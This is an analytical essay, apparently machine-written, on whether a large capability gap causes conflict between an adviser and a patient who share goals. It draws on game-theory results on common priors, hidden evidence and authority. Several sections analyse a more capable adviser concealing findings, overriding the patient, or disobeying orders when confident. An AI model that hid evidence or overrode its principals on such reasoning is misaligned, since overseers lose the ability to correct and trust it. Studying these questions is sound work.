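# Whether a Large Capability Gap Undermines Cooperation Between Agents With Shared Goals

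## What it means to share goals with a far more capable agent

Two agents have shared goals when they rank all final outcomes in the same order. Economists have modelled such agents since the 1950s, at first to understand organisations, and computer scientists now use closely related models for a person working with an AI assistant. Two agents have a capability gap when one has much more information, reasoning ability, skill or power to act than the other. The question is whether a large capability gap can by itself cause conflict between agents with shared goals.

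Suppose a patient with a serious illness has an adviser, human or machine, whose medical ability far exceeds that of any ordinary doctor. Both want the patient to recover and want nothing else. The adviser has no fee or reputation at stake, and the patient does not mind pain or expense. The adviser recommends an operation, but the patient has read about it, thinks it is too dangerous, and declines. The adviser disagrees, for reasons too long and technical for the patient to follow. The adviser could now give way and watch the patient get worse, describe the risks selectively, or go ahead without permission. All of these look like conflict, even though neither of them has a selfish motive.

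### Senses of "shared goals"

In the strict sense, the patient and the adviser share goals if they rank every possible final outcome the same way, with full recovery above partial recovery and partial recovery above death. This sense is the relevant one here because it leaves no difference in what the two ultimately want.

Agents who share a goal can still prefer different means. A patient may want to wait while his adviser wants to operate because they disagree about what will happen if he waits. If surgery matters to both of them only as a route to recovery, they share a goal, although people often mistakenly describe such a pair as having different goals ("she wants surgery, he doesn't").

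An adviser might also want whatever the patient wants. Suppose that after months of treatment the patient comes to prefer a quiet death at home to another operation. An adviser whose fixed goal is the patient's recovery no longer shares the patient's goals, while one who wants what the patient wants still does, but must find out what that is and could get it wrong. Computer scientists study something close to this relation in assistance games, where a human and an AI receive the same reward but only the human starts out knowing what produces it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a version in which the human's reward stays fixed throughout, so it does not model a change of mind like the patient's.

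The mathematical argument requires slightly more than a common ranking of outcomes. Suppose the adviser and the patient both value full recovery at 1 and death at 0, but the adviser values partial recovery at 0.5 and the patient values it at 0.8. An operation with a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of death is worth 0.7 to each of them. The adviser therefore prefers the operation to a guaranteed partial recovery and the patient does not, even though they rank the three outcomes identically and agree about the odds. Game theorists exclude such disagreements by working with a common-payoff game, in which each outcome gives every player the same payoff. The rest of the argument for optimism depends on this stronger condition, which someone who claims to "want what you want" may not satisfy.

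### What the gap consists of, and what counts as conflict

A medical adviser may have information the patient lacks, such as scan results, or may reason better from the same information. The adviser may also have more skill, such as the ability to perform an operation, or more power, such as control over which drugs the patient receives. These advantages need not go together. The patient knows some things the adviser doesn't, such as where it hurts, and a brilliant adviser who can only send letters has little power to override anybody.

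Standard game theory can represent most differences in capability. It models extra information as a more precise signal about the state of the world, and extra skill or power as a larger set of available actions. Differences in reasoning are harder to represent, because players in standard models work out every consequence of what they know, so none can reason better than another. Results about informed and uninformed players therefore apply much better to an adviser who has seen more scans than to one who understands the same scan more deeply.

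As for conflict, it cannot mean a clash of interests here, because the case rules that out. It covers the following:

- override: one party acts against or without the other's decision on a matter that was the other's to decide;
- concealment: one party withholds or distorts information that the other would use;
- refusal of good advice;
- joint results worse than one of the parties could have reached alone.

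The last item may involve no quarrel, and some readers will find "conflict" a strained word for it. It belongs on the list because two people who both want a recovery have failed to cooperate if together they make it less likely than one of them would have alone.

### The case for expecting no trouble

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan. When interests differ, the outcome that is best for the players jointly is often not an equilibrium. In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson describes a game, based on one of Robert Aumann's, in which two players could each receive 4. This outcome is not an equilibrium because the first player can switch plans and receive 5, leaving the second with 1. Even with a trusted mediator who gives each player private instructions, the highest equal payoff they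 can sustain is about 3.33 each.

In a common-payoff game, by contrast, neither agent can gain by departing alone from the optimal policy pair, meaning the two rules of action that together give the highest expected shared payoff. If the adviser could gain by departing from it, the patient would gain equally, and the pair would not have been optimal. The optimal pair is therefore always an equilibrium, and Emmons and colleagues note that this holds for their human and AI players in particular.

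The players may still not find it. Suppose the adviser prescribes either a new drug or a standard one, and the patient, at home, follows either the regimen for the new drug or the standard regimen. Each entry in the table is the chance of recovery, which is the payoff to both.

| | Patient follows the new regimen | Patient follows the standard regimen |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser prescribes the new drug | 90% | 10% |
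| Adviser prescribes the standard drug | 10% | 60% |

The new drug with the new regimen is an equilibrium. So is the standard drug with the standard regimen, because either party who switches alone lowers the chance of recovery from 60% to 10%. The adviser should prescribe the new drug only if the chance that the patient will follow the new regimen is at least 5 in 13, or about 38%. In a third equilibrium, each party chooses the new option with that probability, and the chance of recovery is about 41%, lower than the 60% they would get if both chose the standard treatment.

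The adviser's superior ability alone does not fix this. An adviser who understands the table perfectly and correctly predicts that the patient will stay with the standard regimen should prescribe the standard drug. Talking beforehand solves the problem as long as the patient hears the adviser's message, understands it and has no reason to doubt it.

### Why better information cannot hurt

If the adviser runs an additional test, the pair can still carry out any plan they had before by ignoring the result, so their best achievable payoff cannot fall. The same holds if the adviser gains new skills or powers, because every old plan remains available. On this reasoning, widening the adviser's lead in any of these ways can raise what the pair is able to achieve but cannot lower it.

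*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) proves a more general result about information. It covers games, including all common-payoff games, in which one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other feasible combination. In such a game the best combination is an equilibrium payoff, and no equilibrium under less precise information gives any player more. Conversely, the paper proves that when the set of feasible payoffs forces a trade-off between players, there is some game with that set of payoffs in which a player strictly prefers an equilibrium under poorer information to every equilibrium under better information.

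In ordinary games, a player who learns more while everyone else's information stays the same may end up with less in equilibrium. For example, a buyer may refuse to deal with a seller who has had the goods inspected. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that the usual comparison is between two different games. If both situations are placed inside a single larger game, the better-informed player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. So even with opposed interests, the harm from information depends partly on how one frames the comparison, while the common-payoff result does not depend on this choice.

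This has a limit. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) ranks one arrangement of information above another by the highest payoff that players can reach under it, which may not be the payoff they get. The patient and the adviser could both learn a great deal about the two drugs and still end up in the 60% cell of the table.

The theorems of 2003 and 2010 concern games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. An adviser and a patient, however, deal with each other over months, and the adviser's actions can change what the patient gets to see. Emmons and colleagues extended the result to this setting. They showed that there is always some optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole leaves the human's information intact, although single actions within an optimal policy may obstruct that information.

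### Teams, and the problem of honest reporting

Economists study agents with shared goals as teams. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) opened the study of organisations whose members share a purpose, and Marschak and Roy Radner developed it together. Radner (2018) defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Common beliefs here means that members start from the same prior, the probabilities an agent holds before seeing the evidence in question, though they may then see different evidence.

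Team theorists ask who should observe what, who should tell whom, and who should decide. They do not ask how to keep members honest because, as Groves explains in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), a standard team problem contains no incentive problem "since there is no conflict of interest". Groves then asks how the head of an ordinary organisation could make employees behave like a team, and compares two familiar pay schemes. Under the first, the head pays a worker for making the correct decision and dismisses a worker who does not. This requires the head to know what the correct decision was, which the head cannot be expected to know if the worker is the expert. Under the second, each worker receives a fixed share of the organisation's total payoff. The head then only needs to observe the total, even if the worker is far more capable, because a worker paid this way already wants to make the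 right decision. The drawback is that one worker's mistake lowers everyone's pay, and the scheme gives no way to tell who was at fault.

A patient can't check an expert adviser's decisions, but doesn't need to if the adviser gains only when the patient recovers.

Honest reporting becomes the central difficulty once interests differ, and economists have built a branch of cooperative game theory around it. *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy* (Wilson, 1978) examines which allocations of goods are stable when traders know different things. The core is the set of allocations that no group of traders could improve on by withdrawing and trading among themselves. Which allocations qualify depends on how much the group's members tell each other. *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges and Serrano, 2011) explains that Wilson proposed two versions. In the coarse core,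 a group can object to an allocation using only facts that are already common knowledge among its members. In the fine core, it can use anything its members could learn by pooling what they know. Wilson proved that stable allocations always exist in the coarse version and gave examples where none exist in the fine one.

Communication can do harm in these economies by preventing insurance. Two farmers who each fear a flood can agree to compensate each other, but if they learn beforehand whose field will flood, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree. The 2005 reprint of *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy* includes an example in which the core is empty for this reason. Agents with a common payoff cannot insure each other, because any loss falls on both equally.

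Another of Myerson's examples shows how trade can be lost when a buyer cannot trust a seller's word. A seller's stock is either good or bad, and only the seller knows which. Good stock is worth $40 a unit to the seller and $50 to the buyer, and bad stock is worth $20 and $30. Trade would create $10 of value per unit in either case. But if good stock sold freely at $50, every seller of bad stock would claim to have good stock. In the efficient arrangement that Myerson describes, the seller of bad stock sells all of it at $30 and gains $10 a unit. The seller of good stock sells only a third of it, at $50. This limit removes the bad seller's incentive to lie, since lying would earn $30 a unit on only a third of the stock, which again averages $10 across all of it. Two thirds of the good stock stays unsold, and the value of trading it is lost, only because the buyer cannot take the seller's word.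 *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1982) includes this loss in a general theory of bargaining through "virtual utility", a version of a player's payoff that exaggerates its difference from the payoffs of those who might impersonate that player.

With a common payoff the waste disappears, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $t_i$ be what agent $i$ knows, let $t$ be everything the agents know between them, and let $u(d,t)$ be the expected shared payoff from decision $d$ given $t$. Suppose the agents agree on a rule $d^*$ that picks the best decision for whatever they jointly report. If agent $i$ reports $t_i'$ instead of the truth while the others are honest, the rule picks the best decision for the wrong facts, and

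$$u(d^*(t),t) \;\ge\; u(d^*(t_i',t_{-i}),t),$$

where $t_{-i}$ is what the others know. The inequality holds for every $t$, so no agent ever expects to gain from a lie. The argument does assume that $u(d,t)$ is the same number for everybody. If the agents have different priors, one of them may expect the rule to misuse the truth.

The proof also assumes that the agents are free to choose a sensible rule. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2009) observes that for a committee without conflicts of interest, it is easy to design a procedure that collects its members' information honestly and efficiently. An arbitrary procedure may do much worse. Suppose an operation is equally likely to help or to harm, and it goes ahead only if both the adviser and the patient vote for it. The adviser judges correctly 90% of the time and the patient 60%, independently. If both vote honestly, they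 decide correctly 75% of the time, while the adviser alone would be right 90% of the time.

Yet voting honestly is a mistake even given the patient's own goals. The patient's vote changes the decision only when the adviser has voted yes, and in that case the operation is about 86% likely to help even if the patient's own judgement is against it, so the patient should always vote yes. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* reports the same problem in a model where voters choose between two alternatives. They all prefer the better one, but sincere voting by all of them is still not an equilibrium. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, shows that strategic voting can still work well. Whenever sincere voting would make a group outperform its individual members, strategic voters with common interests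 also have an equilibrium in which the group does so, because the best joint plan is an equilibrium and is at least as good as sincere voting.

### What the result takes for granted

The optimistic result is correct, and anyone who thinks a capability gap leads to conflict has to say which of the result's assumptions fails. Four of them matter, and each can fail even while the adviser and the patient both want only the patient's recovery.

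They must have common priors. Otherwise they can look at the same scan, report everything honestly, and still favour different treatments.

The agents must be able to communicate fully. The proof assumes that each can pass all its knowledge to the other without any time or effort. But an adviser's knowledge may come from twenty years of cases, which the patient cannot absorb before the operation.

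Both agents must be certain that they share goals. In a common-payoff game, the patient knows that the adviser has the same payoff because the game is defined that way. A real patient can judge only by the adviser's word and record, and an adviser with other motives would give the same assurances.

Finally, both must play competently, which is difficult because good joint plans are hard to find even for agents who agree about everything. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts how Radner showed that the best rules are linear in one well-behaved class of problems, and how Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved the general problem NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. For partially observable assistance games, which unfold over time, Emmons and colleagues point out that finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard, so no method can solve every case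 in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A very capable adviser may find a good plan anyway, but the patient still has to carry out half of it.

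## How differing beliefs produce disagreement over means

The first of the four assumptions behind the optimistic result was that the agents have common priors. The patient may have started out thinking that operations of this kind usually go badly, and the adviser that they usually go well. If they differ only because they have seen different cases, a well-known theorem implies that honest talk should remove the disagreement, but if they started from different priors, the disagreement can persist however much they talk.

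### Aumann's agreement theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability once their estimates are common knowledge between them. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their estimates common knowledge by stating them aloud, without describing the evidence behind them.

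To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the adviser gives the operation a 70% chance of success, and let $E$ be everything that is common knowledge between the adviser and the patient. Every observation the adviser could have made that is consistent with $E$ must lead to an estimate of 70%, or the 70% would not be common knowledge. The shared prior's probability of success given $E$ is an average of these estimates, so it is also 70%. If the patient's estimate of 40% were also common knowledge, the same steps would show that this probability is 40%, which is a contradiction.

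Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as a four-state example from Aumann shows. In a medical version, the patient has one of four equally likely conditions, W, X, Y or Z, and the operation helps only in W and Z. The adviser's test separates W and X from Y and Z, while the patient can tell only whether the condition is Z. If it is W, the adviser puts the chance that the operation will help at one half, the patient puts it at one third, and each can work out the other's estimate. They still differ because the patient thinks the condition might be Y, in which case the adviser would not know the patient's estimate. Stating their estimates aloud resolves the disagreement. The patient's "one third" rules out Z, so an adviser facing Y would then know that the operation is useless. When the adviser still says "one half", the patient can rule out Y and moves to one half too.

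When two parties share a prior but one has much more information, reaching agreement requires one to revise its estimate much further than the other. Suppose the adviser and the patient both start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The adviser has seen 298 tosses, 199 of them heads, and the patient has seen one toss, a tail. The adviser puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 67% and the patient at 33%. After pooling what they know, both say 66%. Aumann points out that the same estimate can come from one toss or from many, so a listener who hears only the number may not know how far to revise their own. If the two keep exchanging revised estimates, however, they end up agreeing.

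### What is left when priors differ

Suppose the decision is now the dose of a drug, measured in units above or below the standard dose. Nobody knows the ideal dose for this patient, and each party's loss is the square of the difference between the dose given and the ideal dose. Before any tests, the patient's best guess is 0 and the adviser's is 2. Each guess has a variance of 1, and each party knows the other's guess but is not persuaded by it.

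A scan then gives a reading $s$, equal to the ideal dose plus random noise with variance $v$. Both parties see the reading and agree about how noisy it is. Someone whose prior guess was $\mu$ should now choose the dose

$$\rho s + (1-\rho)\mu, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1+v}.$$

The reading $s$ has the same weight in both estimates, so the gap between them is $2(1-\rho)$ whatever the scan shows. The last column of the table gives the square of this gap, which is the extra loss each party expects if the other chooses the dose.

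| Evidence both can read | Gap between preferred doses | Extra loss each expects if the other decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| A scan with noise variance 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A scan with noise variance 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The better scan is worth nine independent readings from the poorer one. No finite number of readings brings the gap to zero, but a gap of 0.2 is hardly worth arguing over. The result depends on how firmly the two held their original views. If each prior had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, they would still be about 1.8 apart after the better scan.

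Now suppose only the adviser can read the better scan. It shows 3, and the adviser's estimate rises to 2.9. The patient's estimate stays at 0, so the gap grows from 2 to 2.9. Before looking, the adviser expected the gap to stay at 2 on average, and would expect the same of any scan the patient could not use, however accurate it was.

The patient might still learn something from the adviser's conclusion. After the better scan, the adviser's estimate is always 0.2 higher than the one the patient would have reached from the same reading, so a patient who hears "2.9" can subtract 0.2 and adopt 2.7. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, prove a general version of this for any finite set of states that both parties consider possible. If $p_A$ and $p_P$ are the priors of the adviser and the patient, and $q_A$ and $q_P$ their beliefs after the evidence, then

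$$q_P(\theta) = \frac{q_A(\theta)\,p_P(\theta)/p_A(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} q_A(\theta')\,p_P(\theta')/p_A(\theta')}.$$

The patient never needs to see the evidence, because it does not appear in the formula. But the patient must know the adviser's prior, agree with the adviser about the scan's reliability, and believe that the adviser is reporting honestly. (The adviser must also be able to put the conclusion into words, which is a separate difficulty.) The gap remains if any of these conditions is missing.

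### Why both sides want more evidence

Before the better scan, the adviser expects a reading of about 2, which would raise the patient's estimate to 1.8. The patient expects a reading of about 0, which would lower the adviser's estimate to 0.2. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves that, in general, when there are two possible states, each party expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own prior. Both therefore expect evidence to reduce the disagreement, but they can't both be right about whose belief will change more.

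A particular result can still widen their disagreement. Suppose the adviser thinks an operation has a 50% chance of being the right treatment, the patient thinks 10%, and a test gives the correct answer 80% of the time. A favourable result raises the adviser's estimate to 80% and the patient's to only 31%, widening the gap from 40 points to 49. An unfavourable result lowers the estimates to 20% and 3%. Before the test, both expect the gap to shrink on average, the adviser to about 33 points and the patient to about 26. With more than two states, the theorem needs further conditions on the priors and the evidence. Kartik and colleagues give cases where these conditions don't hold and one party expects the other to move away from its own view.

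So open disagreement at least gives both parties a reason to run the test. The situation is less reassuring once only the adviser knows the result.

### Hiding findings, and working harder to get them

The proof that agents with a common payoff report honestly assumed that, given the facts, everyone expects the same payoff from each decision. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) drops that assumption. Its decision maker and adviser both have the squared loss from the dose example and differ only in their prior means. The adviser spends effort looking for evidence, may not find any, and can hide a finding but cannot fake one.

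With the poorer scan, which has noise variance 1, a patient who is told the reading $s$ takes a dose of $s/2$, while the adviser would prefer $s/2 + 1$. Suppose a patient who hears nothing stays at a dose of 0. If the reading is −2, disclosure would lead to a dose of −1, but the adviser wants 0 and so keeps quiet. If the reading is −6, the adviser wants −2 and discloses, because the resulting dose of −3 is closer to −2 than 0 is. The adviser hides readings between −4 and 0, where the evidence counts against the adviser's opinion but not strongly enough to overturn it.

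A sensible patient will suspect this and treat silence as mildly bad news. If the adviser obtains a reading half the time, then in equilibrium the patient responds to silence with a dose of about −0.19, and the adviser hides readings between about −4.4 and −0.4. The same suspicion hurts an adviser who really found nothing, which Che and Kartik call the prejudicial effect.

In this example, the adviser loses by being free to hide readings. By the adviser's estimate, the patient's suspicion adds 0.81 to the expected loss whenever there is no reading, or about 0.41 on average, while the chance to hide unwelcome readings is worth less than 0.03. The adviser would do better to promise in advance to publish every reading, if the patient could enforce the promise. Enforcement is needed because the adviser will want to break the promise once an unwelcome reading arrives.

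Alonso and Câmara study a persuader who makes the choice in advance, by designing a test whose result everyone will see. In one of their examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a project. The project's value is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the value the bureaucrat expects. The bureaucrat initially expects 1.7 and the politician only 1.1. The politician therefore expects a fully revealing test to lower the bureaucrat's effort, but expects a test that reveals only whether the value is 1.5 to raise it to 1.8, because the two disagree about how likely each result is. They show that, under mild conditions, some such test helps the persuader for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states and the other party acts on an expected value.

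However, the politician and the bureaucrat want different things. Alonso and Câmara also give the condition under which a fully revealing test is best for the persuader. An adviser who shares the patient's payoffs always meets it, because a patient who knew the ideal dose for certain would choose exactly what the adviser wants. Shared goals therefore protect the patient from slanted tests if a test exists that can reveal the ideal dose with certainty. When only imperfect tests are available, the adviser may again prefer some kinds of imperfection to others.

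Disagreement also makes the adviser work harder. If the result of the poorer scan will be public, an adviser who shares the patient's opinion gains only 0.5 from running it, because it cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5. An adviser whose prior mean is 2 gains 3.5. The extra 3 comes from persuasion, since the scan reduces the gap between the patient's dose and the dose the adviser wants from 2 units to 1. An adviser who can hide the result has a further incentive to find something, because the patient will be suspicious if the adviser reports nothing. Che and Kartik show that a decision maker choosing among otherwise identical advisers should pick one who disagrees at least slightly, because for small differences of opinion the extra effort outweighs the loss from hidden findings.

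This benefit probably shrinks as the adviser becomes more capable, because it depends on evidence taking effort to find. Che and Kartik prove that a like-minded adviser is best if the chance of finding evidence is fixed. An adviser who can obtain almost any available evidence with little effort doesn't need the extra motive but still has a reason to hide some of it. The adviser also bears the burden of that effort alone, so the two do not strictly share goals in this part of the model.

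From the outside, a difference of opinion can look just like a difference of goals. In the example with the poorer scan, the adviser hides exactly the same readings as one who agreed with the patient about the facts but wanted the dose to be 1 unit too high. Only effort tells them apart: with public results, Che and Kartik find that the adviser with the different goal has no more reason to look for evidence than a like-minded one. A patient who discovers a hidden scan therefore cannot conclude that the adviser wants something else, or that the adviser doesn't. (Advisers may also hide findings out of fear for their reputation.)

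### Control and disobedience

In a common-payoff game with common priors and full communication, it does not matter who makes the final decision, but when priors differ, it matters to both parties. Before any scan, the patient and the adviser would each accept up to 4 extra units of loss to choose the dose, and each would think it a mistake to let the other choose.

Van den Steen (2008), in *Authority versus Persuasion*, models a manager who gives an order to an employee who openly disagrees with it. Both gain if the project succeeds. There are two possible actions, one of which is correct, and the manager can impose a penalty $c$ for disobedience. The employee believes with probability $\nu$ that the action the manager forbids is the correct one. If the right action raises the chance of success by $\alpha$, and success is worth $\gamma$ to the employee, then the employee disobeys when

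$$c < \alpha\gamma(2\nu - 1).$$

Here $2\nu - 1$ is the difference between the employee's confidence in the forbidden action and in the ordered one. The employee is more likely to disobey when the decision matters more, when they are more confident in the forbidden action, and when $\gamma$ is higher, meaning they care more about the common goal. An employee who didn't care whether the project succeeded would obey any order backed by a penalty.

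When a manager combines orders with evidence, the evidence can lead an employee either to obey or to disobey. Suppose $\alpha\gamma = 1$ and the penalty for disobeying is 0.4. An employee who is 80% confident in their own view disobeys, because the penalty is below the threshold of 0.6. If a test that is right 70% of the time then favours the manager, the employee's confidence falls to 63% and the threshold to 0.26, so the employee obeys while still disagreeing. An employee who is 60% confident would obey without the test. If the test goes against the manager, that employee's confidence rises to 78% and the threshold to 0.56, so the employee disobeys. Van den Steen notes that a manager with strong authority may avoid gathering evidence for this reason.

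Van den Steen (2010), in *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, argues that firms give managers authority over employees who openly disagree by concentrating the ownership of assets and by making pay depend only weakly on results. Weak incentives lower $\gamma$, which reduces the temptation to disobey. Nobody can lower $\gamma$ this way for an adviser whose only aim is the patient's recovery, because caring about that outcome is the entire shared goal.

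Letting the person who disagrees decide can change how much effort they make. Van den Steen argues in *The Limits of Authority* that people work harder on their own decisions because they think those decisions are better, and effort seems more worthwhile on a good plan. But Che and Kartik find that advisers who get to decide put less effort into looking for evidence, because they have nobody left to persuade. Both effects can occur together because they concern different kinds of work. A surgeon allowed to choose the operation may perform it with more care but order fewer tests beforehand.

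In the employment model, the agent who disagrees is the weaker one. A far more capable adviser is often very confident, and its decisions may matter a great deal, so the right-hand side of the inequality is large. The patient may also have few ways to penalize disobedience. If such an adviser compares only expected outcomes, it will follow the patient's instructions only when the two nearly agree.

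### Whose expected payoff should a joint plan maximise?

The optimal policy pair was the pair of rules with the highest expected shared payoff. If the parties' priors differ, each policy pair has two expected payoffs, one under each party's prior, and usually no pair is best under both.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied groups that try to act like a single rational person by combining their members' probabilities into one set and, separately, their values into another. They proved that no such method can always respect the choices on which all members agree, unless one member's beliefs prevail.

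Agents with a common payoff avoid the worst of this because they share one set of values and need to combine only their beliefs. They can take a weighted average of the two priors and maximise the shared payoff under that average. If both parties think one plan is better than another, the average will also rank it higher. With equal weights and no scan, the dose is 1 and each party expects a loss of 2, compared with 1 if they got their own way, 5 if the other did, and 3 if they tossed a coin. The agents still lack a reason to choose one set of weights over another. The adviser may propose nine to one on grounds of expertise, but the patient's prior already includes the patient's opinion of that expertise.

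Critch (2017), in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, considered a machine that serves two parties with different beliefs. If no change to the machine's policy could make one party better off, by that party's own estimate, without making the other worse off, then each party's weight must also grow or shrink according to how well their beliefs predicted what the machine observed. In the dose example, suppose the weights start equal and the poorer scan reads 2, as the adviser expected. The adviser's weight rises to 73% and the patient's falls to 27%. The adviser now wants a dose of 2 and the patient a dose of 1, so the joint plan sets it at 1.73.

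Both parties can accept this rule in advance, because each expects the readings to favour their own view. Afterwards, the patient still thinks the right dose is 1 and wants to renegotiate. If the adviser keeps to the agreement, the patient gets a dose they now believe is wrong.

### Must rational agents have the same prior?

Some economists would say this trouble comes from a mistake, because fully rational agents cannot have different priors. John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann observed that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. But he added that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

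The economist Robin Hanson gives a more direct argument in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, on Overcoming Bias. It matters to a rational agent where its prior came from. If you learned that a probe in your brain had randomly changed your prior a few minutes ago, you would want to undo the change. Hanson therefore imagines that each agent, before it knows anything, has beliefs about both the world and which priors the agents will receive. He proposes that an agent's prior should match what these earlier beliefs imply once the agent learns who received which prior. Each agent must then regard its own prior as informative about the world, and everyone else's as adding nothing further. An agent with an unusual prior has to believe that some special process tied its prior, but not the others', to the truth. That is hard to believe if everyone's priors came from the same sort of genes and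 upbringing.

This is a good argument against stubbornness between people, but it is weaker between a person and a machine, because their beliefs have different origins. An adviser trained on millions of medical records could reasonably think that its starting opinions are more accurate than the patient's. If the patient agreed, the patient should move towards the adviser's view, and the disagreement would end even though the two began with different priors. But the patient would first need a reason to trust the way the adviser's opinions were formed.

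Hanson's condition also goes beyond the usual rules of Bayesian reasoning. Alonso and Câmara remark that those rules specify how to process new information but mostly don't cover how to form a prior. An agent can therefore satisfy all of them and still reject Hanson's condition.

A more practical limit is that Hanson's priors come before all information, including what the adviser learned from medical records. The guesses of 0 and 2 in the dose example are priors only relative to the scan, and each may rest on years of experience. Even if Hanson is right and the patient and adviser once had a common prior, they would have to share the relevant effects of all that experience to agree again. A patient with an hour before the operation can't do that, so the gap of 2 remains, just as it would if their priors had differed from the start.

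### When greater capability narrows the gap

A more capable adviser can run better scans, and the table shows how much these help when the patient can read them. They help less if the adviser and patient disagree about how accurate the scans are. Suppose the better scan reads 4, and the patient, who distrusts the machine, treats its noise variance as 9 instead of 1/9. The adviser's estimate rises to 3.8 and the patient's to only 0.4, so the gap between their estimates widens from 2 to 3.4, even though both saw the same reading.

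Repeated experience can partly replace a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a person and a model who predict an outcome each day, exchange estimates until they agree, and then see what happened. Both parties must be calibrated conditional on the other's previous estimate. For example, on days when the model predicts 70% just after the person predicts 40%, the event must happen 70% of the time. Over enough days, two such parties come within $\epsilon$ of each other after at most $1/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ rounds on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the days. For agreement within 10 percentage points on 90% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If they exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, and meet a similar calibration condition, the limit for the same values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ falls to 100. Their final predictions are also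 more accurate than either party's first ones.

Calibration requires a record of results but not a common prior. A patient who keeps guessing 0 when the ideal dose averages 2 will fail the calibration test, and can see this from the results. The theorem does not help a patient who faces one operation and will never learn what the alternative would have done.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a way for a person and an AI to reach agreement without a common prior or a long record. They exchange messages until their beliefs fit some single prior, which both then adopt for the rest of the conversation. For one task, this takes at most on the order of $D + 1/(\epsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages, where $D$ is the number of possible states of the task. The $D$ term disappears if they start with a common prior. Without one, it can be enormous, since a medical case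 described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible states. Nayebi also proves a lower bound that does not grow with $D$, so a faster method may exist. But the upper bound is already for parties that can reason without limit, so making the AI more capable would not shorten the conversation.

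## Limits on what the more capable agent can explain

The optimistic result also assumed that agents can communicate fully. Even if the adviser and the patient have the same prior, trust each other, and withhold nothing on purpose, there may be no words that would convey the adviser's knowledge to the patient, or the adviser may not know which words would.

### When silence has two possible causes

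In *Language Barriers* (2009), Blume and Board model a speaker who knows something useful and a listener who has to act on it. Both receive the same payoff, but only the speaker knows which messages the speaker can send.

In a medical version of their first example, an adviser knows the exact ideal dose of a drug, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each party's loss is again the square of the error in the dose. The adviser and the patient share almost no language. The adviser can always stay silent, and it has a 50% chance of also knowing the patient's word for "more", but the patient can't tell whether it does.

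The problem would be easy if the patient could tell whether the adviser had the word "more". An adviser known to have it would say it when the ideal dose is above 0.5 and otherwise stay silent, so the patient would take 0.75 after hearing "more" and 0.25 after silence. If the adviser were known to lack the word, silence would tell the patient nothing about the ideal dose, and the patient would take 0.5.

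A patient who can't tell has to find one response to silence that suits both possibilities. Perhaps the adviser wants a low dose, or perhaps it wants a high one and has no way to ask. The patient therefore takes more than 0.25 after silence. This in turn changes what the adviser should do when it does have the word. If the ideal dose is slightly above 0.5, silence now brings the patient closer to it than "more" would. Let $\theta$ be the ideal dose above which the adviser says "more", and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the doses the patient takes after silence and after "more". Then

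$$a_0=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\theta\cdot\tfrac{\theta}{2}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\theta},\qquad a_1=\frac{1+\theta}{2},\qquad \theta=\frac{a_0+a_1}{2}.$$

The first two equations set each dose equal to the patient's average estimate after the corresponding message. The third places the cutoff where the two doses are equally far from the ideal. The solution is $\theta \approx 0.618$, with doses of about 0.427 after silence and 0.809 after "more".

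The patient now learns something from silence about the adviser's vocabulary as well as about the dose. After hearing nothing, the patient should raise the probability that the adviser lacks the word from 50% to about 62%, and take a dose of 0.427. A patient who knew the adviser had the word would take 0.309 instead, and one who knew the adviser lacked it would take 0.5. The payoff is lower because the patient can't tell which case is true and has to take the same dose in both.

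| Situation | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The two never communicate | 0.083 |
| The adviser has the word half the time, and the patient can't tell when | 0.061 |
| The adviser has the word half the time, and the patient can tell when | 0.052 |
| The adviser always has the word, and the patient knows it | 0.021 |

The patient's uncertainty about the adviser's vocabulary raises the loss by about 17%, from 0.052 to 0.061. The missing word itself increases the loss more. But if the patient ignored the uncertainty and always treated silence as a request for a low dose, the expected loss would be 0.083, the same as if the two had never communicated.

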